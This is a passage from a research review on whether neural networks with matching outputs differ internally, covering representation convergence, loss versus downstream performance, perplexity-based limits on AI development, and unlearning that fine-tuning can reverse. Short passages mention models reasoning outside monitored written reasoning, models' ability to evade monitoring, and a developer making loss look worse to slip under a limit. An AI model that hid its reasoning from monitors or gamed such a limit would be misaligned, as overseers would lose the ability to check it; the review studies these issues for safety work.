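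The dispute is partly about how much detail belongs in the description of an algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) had already described Clock and Pizza as different ways to carry out one abstract algorithm. In that algorithm, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the output is the number common to all the sets. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The sets in trained networks have less definite boundaries, but the principle is similar.

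Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim that the torus network also shares the solution, because adding pairs of its four coordinates turns the torus into the disc. But this addition loses information. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have the same position on the disc but different positions on the torus, so no function of the disc position can recover the torus position. The two networks' representations in that layer therefore differ by more than a change of coordinates, even if both networks follow the same abstract algorithm.

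Networks trained on modular addition can give the same answers with different hidden states, though a sufficiently abstract description fits them all. That description may be enough to understand how a network adds, but predicting which hidden states will appear, or which pairs of numbers will be hard for the network, requires the details it leaves out.

The recurrent networks discussed earlier also learned more varied solutions for switching between rhythms than for keeping a running total. This may be because a running total has one correct value at each moment, while any rhythm within a range counted as correct in the rhythm task.

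### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as models become larger and more capable, their hidden states converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learned from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. For example, if a vision model gives two photographs similar hidden states, a language model tends to give their captions similar hidden states. If the hypothesis is right, it may matter less in practice that many different internal computations can produce the same outputs, because training would lead large models to similar ones.

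The evidence consisted of similarity scores that rose with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can get higher scores even when their hidden states are unrelated.

The first reason is that when hidden states are wide and there are few inputs to compare, some patterns match by chance. CKA, the score based on similarity matrices, adds up squared quantities, so these chance matches accumulate instead of cancelling. For hidden states made of independent random numbers, CKA is roughly d/(n + d), with d numbers in each hidden state and n inputs. With 1,000 inputs, this is 0.09 for hidden states of 100 numbers, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.8 for 4,000. The effect is smaller for real hidden states because their numbers are correlated with each other.

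The second reason is that deeper models have more layers to compare. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare each layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304. The more pairs there are, the higher the best score is likely to be by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that the hidden state for a photograph of a dog might be compared with the one for a caption about a train. They recalculate the score for many shuffles, including the search for the best pair of layers, and take a high percentile of the results as a threshold. If the original score is s and the threshold is τ, the calibrated score is

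(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

After this correction, the rise in CKA and other global scores with model size largely disappeared. Scores based on nearest neighbours still showed clear agreement between vision and language models. Such a score is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours, measured by distance between hidden states, that are the same in both models. Chance has little effect on these scores. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, unrelated models share about 1% of their neighbours, whatever their width. But the distances to those neighbours did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on a common global geometry.

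A calibrated score above zero shows only that two models' hidden states have more in common than shuffled ones would, which is much weaker than showing that they are the same. The corrected scores no longer show global similarity growing with model size, but the models may still be globally similar.

### Neighbours, distances and the overall structure

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once: the nearest-neighbour scores are local and depend only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. A global measure that doesn't use distances might therefore show that global structure converges too.

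Suppose one model places four inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 10 and 100. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, although the distances are very different. To compare the overall structure in a similar way, You et al. connect all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links, known as a minimum spanning tree. In both models, the tree links each input to the next. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common, which here is 1.

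This score, with the same correction for width and depth, generally rose with capacity across vision and language models, as the nearest-neighbour score did. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations between inputs at local and global scales, but much less on distances.

The tree also reflects local structure. If no distances are tied, it contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. At most two inputs can share such a link, so these make up at least half of the tree's links. Some agreement between the trees therefore follows from agreement between nearest neighbours.

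To test distances, You and colleagues reduce the credit for each shared neighbour or link according to how much its length differs between the models. After rescaling the distances, the credit is

exp(−|log D − log D′|/τ)

where D and D′ are the two lengths and τ now sets how strict the test is. At τ = 1, a link twice as long in one model as in the other gets half credit. At τ = 0.01, a difference of 1% reduces the credit to 0.37, and at τ = 0.0001 it leaves practically none.

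The scores fell and the trend with capacity flattened as the test became stricter. The scores had to fall because the credit for a link is never more than 1. A flat trend at the strictest setting is also unsurprising, since separately trained models would rarely agree on a distance to within 0.01%. The results at more tolerant settings are therefore better evidence about whether distances converge.

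### Why would models share their middle layers?

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for one case, the similarity between a model's hidden states for a sentence and for its translation. They assume that language has a hierarchy of hidden structure, and that all languages share the abstract levels but differ at surface levels such as vocabulary. They built pairs of artificial languages this way, with the same higher-level grammar rules and different lower-level ones.

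The best possible way to predict the next token in these languages is to work up from the observed tokens to estimate the abstract symbols behind them, then back down to the next token. If successive layers carry out these steps, the early and late layers handle material specific to one language, and the middle layers hold the shared abstract symbols. The network's representations of a text and its translation should therefore be most similar in the middle layers.

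Transformers trained on the artificial languages followed this pattern, including separate networks each trained on only one language. OLMo-3-7B, a real language model, showed a similar pattern for English and Polish. The theory also predicted that translations would look more alike after removing from each layer whatever a linear map could predict from the layer before, and experiments on real language models confirmed this.

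Doshi and colleagues distinguish similarity from alignment. Two sets of hidden states are similar if they have the same neighbours, and aligned if they also use the same coordinates, so that a linear readout trained on one language works on the other. In their experiments, networks aligned the two languages only when the training data included enough sentences that mixed them. Otherwise, a network could represent the same abstract content in separate directions for each language.

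A second method makes the same optimal predictions on the artificial languages. It estimates the abstract symbols in the same way as the first but replaces the step-by-step descent with a single final step. With four levels of grammar, the first method takes seven steps and the second takes five. Trained transformers had hidden states that fitted one method or the other, depending on the amount of training data and the share of mixed sentences. So even in a theory that explains convergence, optimal predictions do not determine the algorithm.

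### What convergence would settle

If large models trained in ordinary ways nearly always had similar hidden states, someone could predict much of a model's interior from its training and outputs, without inspecting it. Such convergence would not refute the mathematical argument that outputs alone don't fix the internal computation, because one could still recode or rearrange a converged model's hidden layers without changing its outputs.

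The current evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of matching outputs. A vision model and a language model have different kinds of outputs, so any similarity between their hidden states must come from something else, such as structure that images and text share. In comparisons of larger and smaller models, the larger ones usually also perform better. Nielsen and colleagues' experiment with wider networks had a related problem, because the networks' outputs became more alike at the same time as their hidden states. A more direct test would be to compare many pairs of models whose outputs match equally well and check whether hidden states are more similar in pairs of larger models.

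As with the other similarity measures, even perfect agreement on neighbours would not show what the later layers do with the hidden states. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers makes this worse. For example, Doshi and colleagues' two methods share the whole upward stage, so two transformers could score highly on those layers while using different algorithms to produce the next token.

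## Does equal loss mean equal performance on other tasks?

Two models with the same loss can perform very differently on other tasks, although loss is usually a good guide to performance when developers build the models the same way. Two recent language models differed by 0.004 in loss but by 15 percentage points in their scores on school mathematics problems. Equal loss is the weakest of the four grades of match, but it is the one developers rely on most during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text.

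### Two views of pretraining loss

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argued that pretraining loss largely determines how well a model does on downstream tasks. They compared models of different sizes at different points in training and found that models with the same loss had about the same downstream scores, whatever their size. All the models used the same training data and tokenizer.

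*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu et al., 2023) had already reported exceptions. Liu and colleagues produced models with equal loss by continuing training after the loss had stopped improving, using a larger model, or changing the training algorithm. The models' downstream performance differed, and those in flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less, did better. Liu and colleagues attributed the differences to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Many settings of the weights have the same loss, and an optimiser reaches some more readily than others.

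Flatness can't be the whole explanation, because changing a network's weights can alter flatness without changing the function it computes. For example, the three-weight network from earlier is far more sensitive to weight noise with a = 10 and c = 0.4 than with a = 1 and c = 4. Its minimum is therefore much sharper, but it performs equally well on every task. Flatness might still correlate with good performance among the solutions that training finds.

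### Equal test scores, different stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) studied a broader version of the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently on other kinds of data.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people I changes according to

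dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D

Here S is the number of people still susceptible in a population of N, D is the average number of days someone is infectious, and β is the rate at which an infected person infects others when everyone is susceptible. Early on, S is close to N, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Suppose early case counts grow at a rate of 0.25 per day. Then β = 0.5 with D = 4 fits them, and so does β = 0.35 with D = 10. The first pair predicts that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 36%. We can't determine which pair is right from early case counts alone, however many we collect.

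D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained neural networks to classify images, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test images hardly varied, but accuracy on corrupted versions, such as pixelated ones, varied much more. Networks that screen photographs of the retina for eye disease also differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

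### An optimiser that aims for better solutions

If some solutions with the same loss are better than others, it may be possible to steer training towards the better ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this for language models in *Nexus*. A pretraining corpus mixes sources such as mathematics, code and general text, and each source's loss has its own minimum. They hypothesize that weights close to all of these minima will do better on new tasks than weights that are a compromise between minima that are far apart.

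They prove this for a simplified case in which each source's loss is a parabola with curvature a. If there are K sources, and their minima are scattered with variance σ², then

expected loss on a new task = expected training loss + aσ²/K

provided the new task comes from the same distribution as the sources. Take two sources and a curvature of 1. If the minima have a variance of 1 and each source's loss is zero at its own minimum, the expected training loss is 0.25 and the expected loss on a new task is 0.75. If the minima coincide but the loss there is 0.25, both numbers are 0.25. With 50 sources, however, the gap in the scattered case shrinks from 0.5 to 0.02, so the theorem gives less reason to expect a benefit when the corpus is very varied.

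Finding every source's minimum during training would take far too long, so the Nexus method rewards agreement between gradients instead. Ordinary training computes the gradients for several small batches of text at the same weights and adds them up. Nexus takes a small step on a copy of the model after each batch, then passes the copy's total displacement to a standard optimiser, AdamW, in place of the usual gradient. Chen and colleagues show that this approximately minimises

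γ ΣL_i − γ² (K − 1)/(4K) Σ cos(g_i, g_j)

where γ is the size of the small steps, g_i is the gradient of the loss L_i, K is now the number of small steps, and the second sum runs over pairs of different batches. With K = 1 the second term disappears, and in the researchers' test of that version the advantage over AdamW disappeared too.

The table shows three pairs of models with about three billion parameters. The last column shows the average accuracy on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

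| Training | Optimiser | Pretraining loss | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | AdamW | 1.606 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 37.1 |
| Main setting | Nexus | 1.602 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| Twice as many tokens | AdamW | 1.591 | 54.0 | 33.0 | 38.0 |
| Twice as many tokens | Nexus | 1.588 | 62.0 | 33.0 | 41.7 |
| Different step-size schedule | AdamW | 1.526 | 60.0 | 32.0 | 41.0 |
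| Different step-size schedule | Nexus | 1.528 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 43.4 |

The small differences in loss explain little of the gap in the averages. Muon, a newer optimiser, lowered the loss by 0.029 compared with AdamW and raised the average by 2.3 points. At that rate, the 0.004 difference in the main setting would add about 0.3 points, but Nexus gained 3.2. In a pair of smaller models, the losses were equal to three decimal places, but Nexus was still 1.7 points ahead. Increasing γ to 0.4 produced a model with a higher loss than AdamW's (1.622) and a slightly higher average (37.7).

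The gains on individual tests are much less stable. The 15-point gain in school mathematics fell to 8 points with more training, and became a one-point loss under the other schedule. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where guessing gives about 25%, AdamW's score fell from 32.8 to 23.4 when the model trained for twice as long. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, so the average gain is better evidence than the 15-point gain in mathematics.

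Closeness to the minima may not explain the gains either. The school mathematics test showed the largest gain, but Nexus reduced the distance to the nearest minimum for school mathematics by only 2.7%. Nexus's gradients also agreed slightly less with the test's gradients than AdamW's did.

Muon had no comparable advantage. When Chen and colleagues plotted downstream loss against pretraining loss during training, the curves for Muon and AdamW almost coincided, so Muon's better results seem to come from its lower pretraining loss. This fits Du and colleagues' view. Earlier work had found that Muon tends to produce weight matrices of higher rank than Adam does, but this internal difference had no visible effect on downstream performance at equal pretraining loss. Nexus does not yet work well with Muon, and the combination did worse on downstream tasks than Nexus with AdamW.

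### Does flatness explain what loss misses?

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared loss and flatness in models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower task. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four real business tasks, each with its own evaluation, using many combinations of step size and batch size. Some runs updated all the weights, and others trained only a small set of added weights. GPT-5.5 then graded 224 of the resulting models, each on 200 held-out examples.

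Among runs that shared a base model and fine-tuning method, those with lower loss on held-out examples usually got better grades. Across the four such groups, the rank correlation between loss and grade ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower loss always came with a better grade. Choosing the run with the lowest loss is therefore reasonable within a group.

Equal loss is not a good reason to expect equal performance from models in different families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of the same size on some of the tasks but got lower grades. Across nine base models from both families, the correlation between loss and grades was only −0.35, although lower loss went with better grades within each family.

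To measure flatness, O'Neill and colleagues sampled tokens from each model and averaged the squared length of the gradient of their log-probabilities. A smaller value means a flatter minimum. Among the nine base models, this measure seemed to predict quality better than loss did, with a correlation of −0.90, but adjusting for model size reduced the correlation to about −0.15, since larger models are both flatter and more capable. Among the fine-tuned models, flatness predicted quality less well than loss did in every group, and in one group the sharper models did better.

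Comparing pairs of runs with losses within 0.01 of each other gave flatness some support. The flatter run got the better grade in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the group, though the 77% figure comes from only 22 pairs.

Flatness was more useful for predicting how much general ability a model kept after fine-tuning. For each of the four tasks, O'Neill and colleagues compared the best model trained with AdamW and the best trained with Muon. In all four comparisons, the Muon model was flatter and followed general instructions better, while quality on the business tasks was about the same. Across these eight models, instruction-following had a correlation of −0.71 with sharpness and −0.36 with loss. The sample is small, and Muon differs from AdamW in other ways that could explain the result. Still, this comparison is closer than the step-size sweep to what Liu and colleagues tested, because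 it changes the algorithm and looks at abilities beyond the training task.

### What a gap in performance says about the hidden layers

When two models with equal loss get different scores on a mathematics test, they give different outputs on some of the questions. This shows that a single loss figure is a coarse summary of a model's outputs. It can't show that the same function allows different internal computations, because the two models compute different functions.

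Differences in loss can cancel out between whole subjects as well as between individual examples. If 5% of the validation text is mathematics, a model whose loss is 0.19 lower than another model's on the mathematics and 0.01 higher on everything else has the same overall loss. The validation text may also contain nothing like the questions in a later test.

Two networks can have equal loss but different accuracy even when their hidden states are identical. For example, two networks might both turn one image into the hidden state (1, 0) and another into (0, 1), but have different output weights. One network's output weights give the correct label a log-odds score of 0.41 for both images, while the other's give it 2.20 for one image and −0.41 for the other. The correct label then has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 in one network and 0.9 and 0.4 in the other, the same as in the example of equal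 loss at the start. Networks 1 and 2, by contrast, have different hidden states but would perform equally on any test.

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compares the hidden states of small networks trained with different optimisers on three versions of a digit-reading task, one after another. Networks trained with an optimiser called Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with AdamW or SGD from the same starting weights. Most of the variation in their hidden states also lay in fewer directions. The researchers tuned each optimiser separately and did not match the networks on loss.

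Part of that difference could also come from a change of coordinates. The hidden states of Networks 1 and 2 differ only by a recoding, yet on the four inputs we used to compare similarity measures, Network 1's vary equally in two directions and Network 2's vary almost entirely in one.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss to decide how fast AI should advance, with perplexity as a shared measure of progress across developers (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so log-perplexity is the same as the loss. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

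Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not exceed a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as replacing today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

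OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models, which have only been pretrained, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year. The models improved more during the earlier period than the slow decline suggests. As Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but had similar pretraining losses, so most of the progress between them came from later stages of training.

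In a December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan notes that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss.

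In the Nexus experiments, Chen and colleagues measured the loss and the test scores of the same model. In these comparisons, the loss is the base model's and the score is the finished model's, so two finished models could differ this much even if they had started from the same base model. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence about what equal loss implies for one trained network. They are still a strong objection to a limit on pretraining loss, because people use the finished models.

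Kaplan's second objection, as reported by 凤凰网, is that a developer could adjust training to make the loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model. As a crude example, suppose a model correctly gives one of two possible tokens a probability of 0.8. Halving its logits lowers that probability to 0.67 and raises the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.54, but the model's first choice stays the same. An auditor could easily detect and reverse this change, but changes made during training might be harder to spot.

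Loss is also hard to compare between companies because their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models assign the same probability to a whole passage, with a total loss of 1,000, the loss per token is 1.0 for a model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and 0.77 for one that splits it into 1,300. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for this, but not for the differences in training that O'Neill and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Qwen may also reflect.

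The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Kaplan suggests also tracking the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

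## If the outputs match, does the interior still matter?

Someone who only needs a network's outputs has good reason to ignore how it computes them. Suppose a hospital replaces the network that reads its scans with another that gives the same probabilities for every possible scan. Its doctors will make the same diagnoses, including the same mistakes. Similarly, a program that uses Network 1 will behave the same if we substitute Network 2.

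The objection that the interior doesn't matter is right provided that the networks agree on every input, not just on a test set, and nobody alters them afterwards. Developers rarely meet both conditions. They test networks on samples, then train them further, compress them, or publish the weights so that others can do the same.

### What can change after a test

Two networks that compute the same function agree on every input, but two that have only matched on a test set may differ on a new one. For example, the network with incoming weights (4, −3) matches Network 1 when x_1 = x_2 but not in general. Anyone who looked at its weights could predict the mismatch, which tests on inputs with x_1 = x_2 would miss.

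Compression can affect two networks differently even if they compute the same function. Suppose we save memory by rounding every weight to the nearest whole number. Network 1's weights are already whole numbers, so nothing changes. In Network 2, each 0.1 becomes 0, so the first layer becomes diag(10, 0) and the second becomes diag(0, 10). Their product is zero, so Network 2 outputs (0, 0) for every input. Many practical methods avoid this by choosing a separate scale for each row of weights, which requires examining the weights.

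Noise in the weights can have a similar effect, as in Braun and colleagues' altered digit classifiers. So can changing a single weight, as in Kumar and colleagues' skull networks.

Further training can change a network much more than rounding does. Attempts to make language models forget things provide some of the clearest evidence of how further training affects networks with matching outputs.

### Copying a model that never learned Korean

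Language models learn dangerous skills, such as how to develop new cyberweapons, along with useful ones. Unlearning methods try to remove the dangerous skills from a trained model, often by fine-tuning it until its outputs no longer show them. At best, such a method would make the model's outputs indistinguishable from those of an oracle, a model that never saw the unwanted material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether matching the oracle's outputs would be enough to remove the skills.

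Their first oracle was a language model with 100 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of English. A reference model of the same design was trained on the same amount of English plus a billion tokens of Korean. A second experiment used models with 300 million parameters and removed multiplication and division instead of Korean. The reference model learned all four arithmetic operations alongside ordinary English text, and answered about 87% of questions correctly both on addition and subtraction and on multiplication and division. The oracle's training data contained no multiplication or division.

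The researchers then trained two students to copy each oracle by minimising the KL divergence from the oracle's next-token probabilities. One student started with the reference model's weights and the other with random weights. The training text included the material left out of the oracle's training, so the students also had to copy the oracle's poor predictions on Korean, or on multiplication and division. For both students, the KL divergence approached zero.

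Finally, Lee and colleagues gave both the students and the oracle a relearning test, training them for 500 more steps on the missing skill. In the language experiment, this came to about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of what the reference model had originally seen. They ran the test with ten step sizes and measured performance every five steps. At each measurement they took the best result across step sizes, since someone trying to restore the skill could also try several.

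The student that started with the reference model's weights regained the skill much faster than the other two models learned it, as measured by loss on Korean and by accuracy on multiplication and division. The student that started with random weights learned at about the same speed as the oracle. Both results held at every step size.

### Why fresh weights behaved differently

The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the oracle's. Once the two match, the derivative is zero and the loss stops changing the weights. If the student's outputs reach that point while parts of its Korean skill are still in the weights, those parts can stay there. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers also turned off weight decay, which routinely pulls all weights towards zero, so nothing else would have removed the leftover parts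 of the skill.

The other student had no leftover ability to predict Korean, because it started with random weights and learned only from the predictions of a model that could not do so.

A network with one hidden unit shows how much the internal details that its outputs don't determine can matter. Its hidden value is h = ax and its output is y = ch, where x is the input and a and c are weights. Suppose the network must learn to output 1 for the input 1. The error is e = 1 − ac, and each training step adds 0.1ec to a and 0.1ea to c.

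| Starting point | a | c | Hidden state for the input 1 | Output for any input | Steps until the output passes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill disconnected from the output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Skill disconnected from the input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Skill never learned | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 56 |

All three networks output zero for every input, so they compute the same function. But two of them already have one of the two weights they need, and they learn about nine times as fast as the third.

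In practice, developers have no oracle to copy, because training one would mean filtering all the data and starting again. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. One method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it sees the unwanted material. Ten training steps of this reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to about 80%. With further training, the model quickly relearned multiplication and division. A randomly initialised student trained to copy the unlearned model relearned them much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

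They also varied how much of the old network survived. They replaced the weights θ of an unlearned model with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, and trained this damaged model to copy the undamaged one. In the main runs β was 0.1, so α = 0.6 shrank every weight to 40% of its value and added a little noise. The training continued until the damaged model had recovered at least 95% of the original's performance on the skills they wanted to keep, or had made one pass through the pretraining data.

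The larger α was, the more slowly the unwanted skill returned. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to α, and even α = 0.2 helped. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 to improve meaningfully. Resistance rose gradually as less of the old network remained, which strengthens the case that the surviving weights were responsible for the skill's return. The amount of noise mattered much less than the amount of shrinking.

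The benefit was less clear in a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. The knowledge was harder to restore afterwards, but the model also scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained the damaged model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as was used in its pretraining.

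### What the relearning test leaves open

The two students matched their oracle very closely, but not exactly, and only on sampled text. KL divergence also gives little weight to unlikely tokens, as we saw with Nielsen and colleagues' construction. The correct Korean token may often be one of these, because the oracle never learned Korean. A student could therefore make that token much more likely than the oracle does and barely change the KL divergence, although the difference would be obvious in the logits or in the loss on Korean text.

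So the students may have computed slightly different functions, and a more sensitive comparison of outputs might have distinguished them without any relearning. But the student with random weights was also an inexact copy. Inexact copying would explain the result only if the other student's remaining errors made Korean easier to learn, for example by slightly favouring the correct tokens.

The result also doesn't show that the first student was still processing Korean internally. In the table above, the two networks with a disconnected skill have hidden states of 1 and 0. In the first, the hidden unit still responds to the input but doesn't affect the output. In the second, the unit never responds to the input, yet the network relearns just as quickly. Fast relearning can therefore come from unused activity or from weights that currently produce no activity. To find out which, one could train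 a simple classifier to recover information about the Korean text from the student's hidden states, and compare the results with the oracle's.

The first student had also trained for longer and on more varied text, which may have made it faster at learning new languages in general. Training both students on a language that neither had seen, such as Finnish, would test this. If the first student learned Finnish faster too, retained Korean would not be the whole explanation.

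These doubts don't change the practical lesson that near-zero KL divergence from a model without a skill did not predict how quickly the skill would return. This matters most to developers who publish their models' weights, because anyone with a suitable computer can then run the 500 training steps. The original objection is much stronger if people can only send questions to a model, not train it.

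### Identical activity, different learning

Perhaps a more thorough test would compare hidden states as well as outputs. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, show that even this would not always settle how a network will learn. They study a recurrent network with N neurons:

dh/dt = −h + (1/N)u(v·h) + mx  
y = (1/N)z·h

Here h is the list of the neurons' activities, x is the input signal, y is the output, and m, u, v and z are lists of N weights. The neurons affect each other only through a single weighted sum of their activities, v·h, which the network feeds back to all of them in the proportions given by u.

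If the network starts at rest, its activity is always a combination of m and u, so we can write h = κ_m m + κ_u u and keep track of just two numbers:

dκ_m/dt = −κ_m + x  
dκ_u/dt = −κ_u + σ_vm κ_m + σ_vu κ_u  
y = σ_zm κ_m + σ_zu κ_u

Each σ is an overlap, the dot product of two weight lists divided by N. For example, σ_vm is v·m/N. Two networks with the same four overlaps always give the same output, even if their thousands of individual weights differ. Ger and Barak call these four overlaps loss-visible.

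To predict how the network will learn, we need six more quantities, all loss-invisible: the overlaps σ_mu and σ_zv, and the squared lengths of m, u, v and z. We can see why they matter in the one-unit network above. Its output depends only on the product ac, but a small training step changes that product by an amount proportional to a² + c². This sum is 2 when a and c are both 1, but about 100 when a is 10 and c is 0.1, although the product is the same. In the recurrent network, squared lengths such as those of z and u have the same role as a² and c².

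Ger and Barak built two networks with the same loss-visible overlaps but different loss-invisible ones, including σ_mu and the length of u. The networks gave the same outputs, and their values of κ_m and κ_u also matched. Adding noise to the inputs did not separate them. Ger and Barak then trained both networks to act as a filter that outputs a running total of the input, with older values fading away, and the outputs soon diverged. One network's loss plateaued before falling, while the other's had no plateau. A calculation using only the ten quantities predicted both curves accurately.

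Ger and Barak describe the two networks' hidden dynamics as identical, but only the dynamics of κ_m and κ_u are. The activities of individual neurons also depend on the vectors m and u. For example, when κ_m and κ_u are both 1, the average squared activity is (‖m‖² + ‖u‖²)/N + 2σ_mu. Someone who recorded every neuron could therefore have told these two networks apart before any training.

The conclusion also holds when every neuron's activity is the same. Suppose a network has one input, two linear hidden units and one output. The first unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1. The second has an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of k. For any input x, the hidden state is (x, 0) and the output is x, whatever k is. If we train the network to give a different output for the input 1, a small gradient step changes the output in proportion to 2 + k². With k = 10, the output changes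 51 times as fast as with k = 0, because training can quickly put the second unit to use.

The layer Jacobians do reveal this difference. The second layer's Jacobian is (1, 0) in one network and (1, 10) in the other. In a linear network, the layer Jacobians are the weight matrices, so if all of them match, the two networks will also learn the same way when trained on the same data with the same method. This supports Gu's proposal to examine derivatives as well as hidden states. A summary of the Jacobians may still be uninformative, though. In Gu's own experiments, Jacobian drift had almost no correlation with how much a network forgot.

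### Traces of earlier training

Loss-invisible quantities can also depend on what a network learned earlier. Ger and Barak trained their linear network on one filter, then on a filter whose memory faded twice as fast, and then on the first filter again. With ordinary gradient descent and very small steps, however, all ten quantities returned to their earlier values. This follows from a conservation law like the one that keeps c² − a² constant in the three-weight network.

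The law no longer holds if the training targets are noisy, or if the developers use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. In both cases, some of the quantities that don't affect the loss settled at new values. Most large models are trained with a relative of Adam and with noisy updates, so there is no reason to expect the law to hold exactly for them.

Ger and Barak also tested networks with a nonlinear function, for which seven of the ten quantities affect the output and three do not. They started with ten pairs of identical networks. One member of each pair learned to remember the direction of the latest pulse, and the other learned to judge the strength of a noisy signal. All 20 then learned to imitate the same teacher network. After the researchers added a little noise to the measurements, a classifier could still tell from the three loss-invisible quantities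 which task a network had learned first, but it did no better than chance with the seven loss-visible ones.

These networks are very simple, and for this test the researchers simulated the equations for the ten quantities instead of training full networks. The equations for nonlinear networks also assume that the weights keep a bell-shaped distribution, an assumption that fails with Adam or large training steps. So the experiment shows that two networks with different histories can end up behaving the same way, but it can't show how much of a large language model's history remains in its weights.

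### What tools that read the interior can add

Monitoring gives researchers another reason to look beyond large models' outputs. Developers often monitor a model by reading its answers and the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic's interpretability team expects this to catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

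One way to find unwritten reasoning is to translate hidden states into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this with two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a hidden state into a description, and the second tries to reconstruct the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction.

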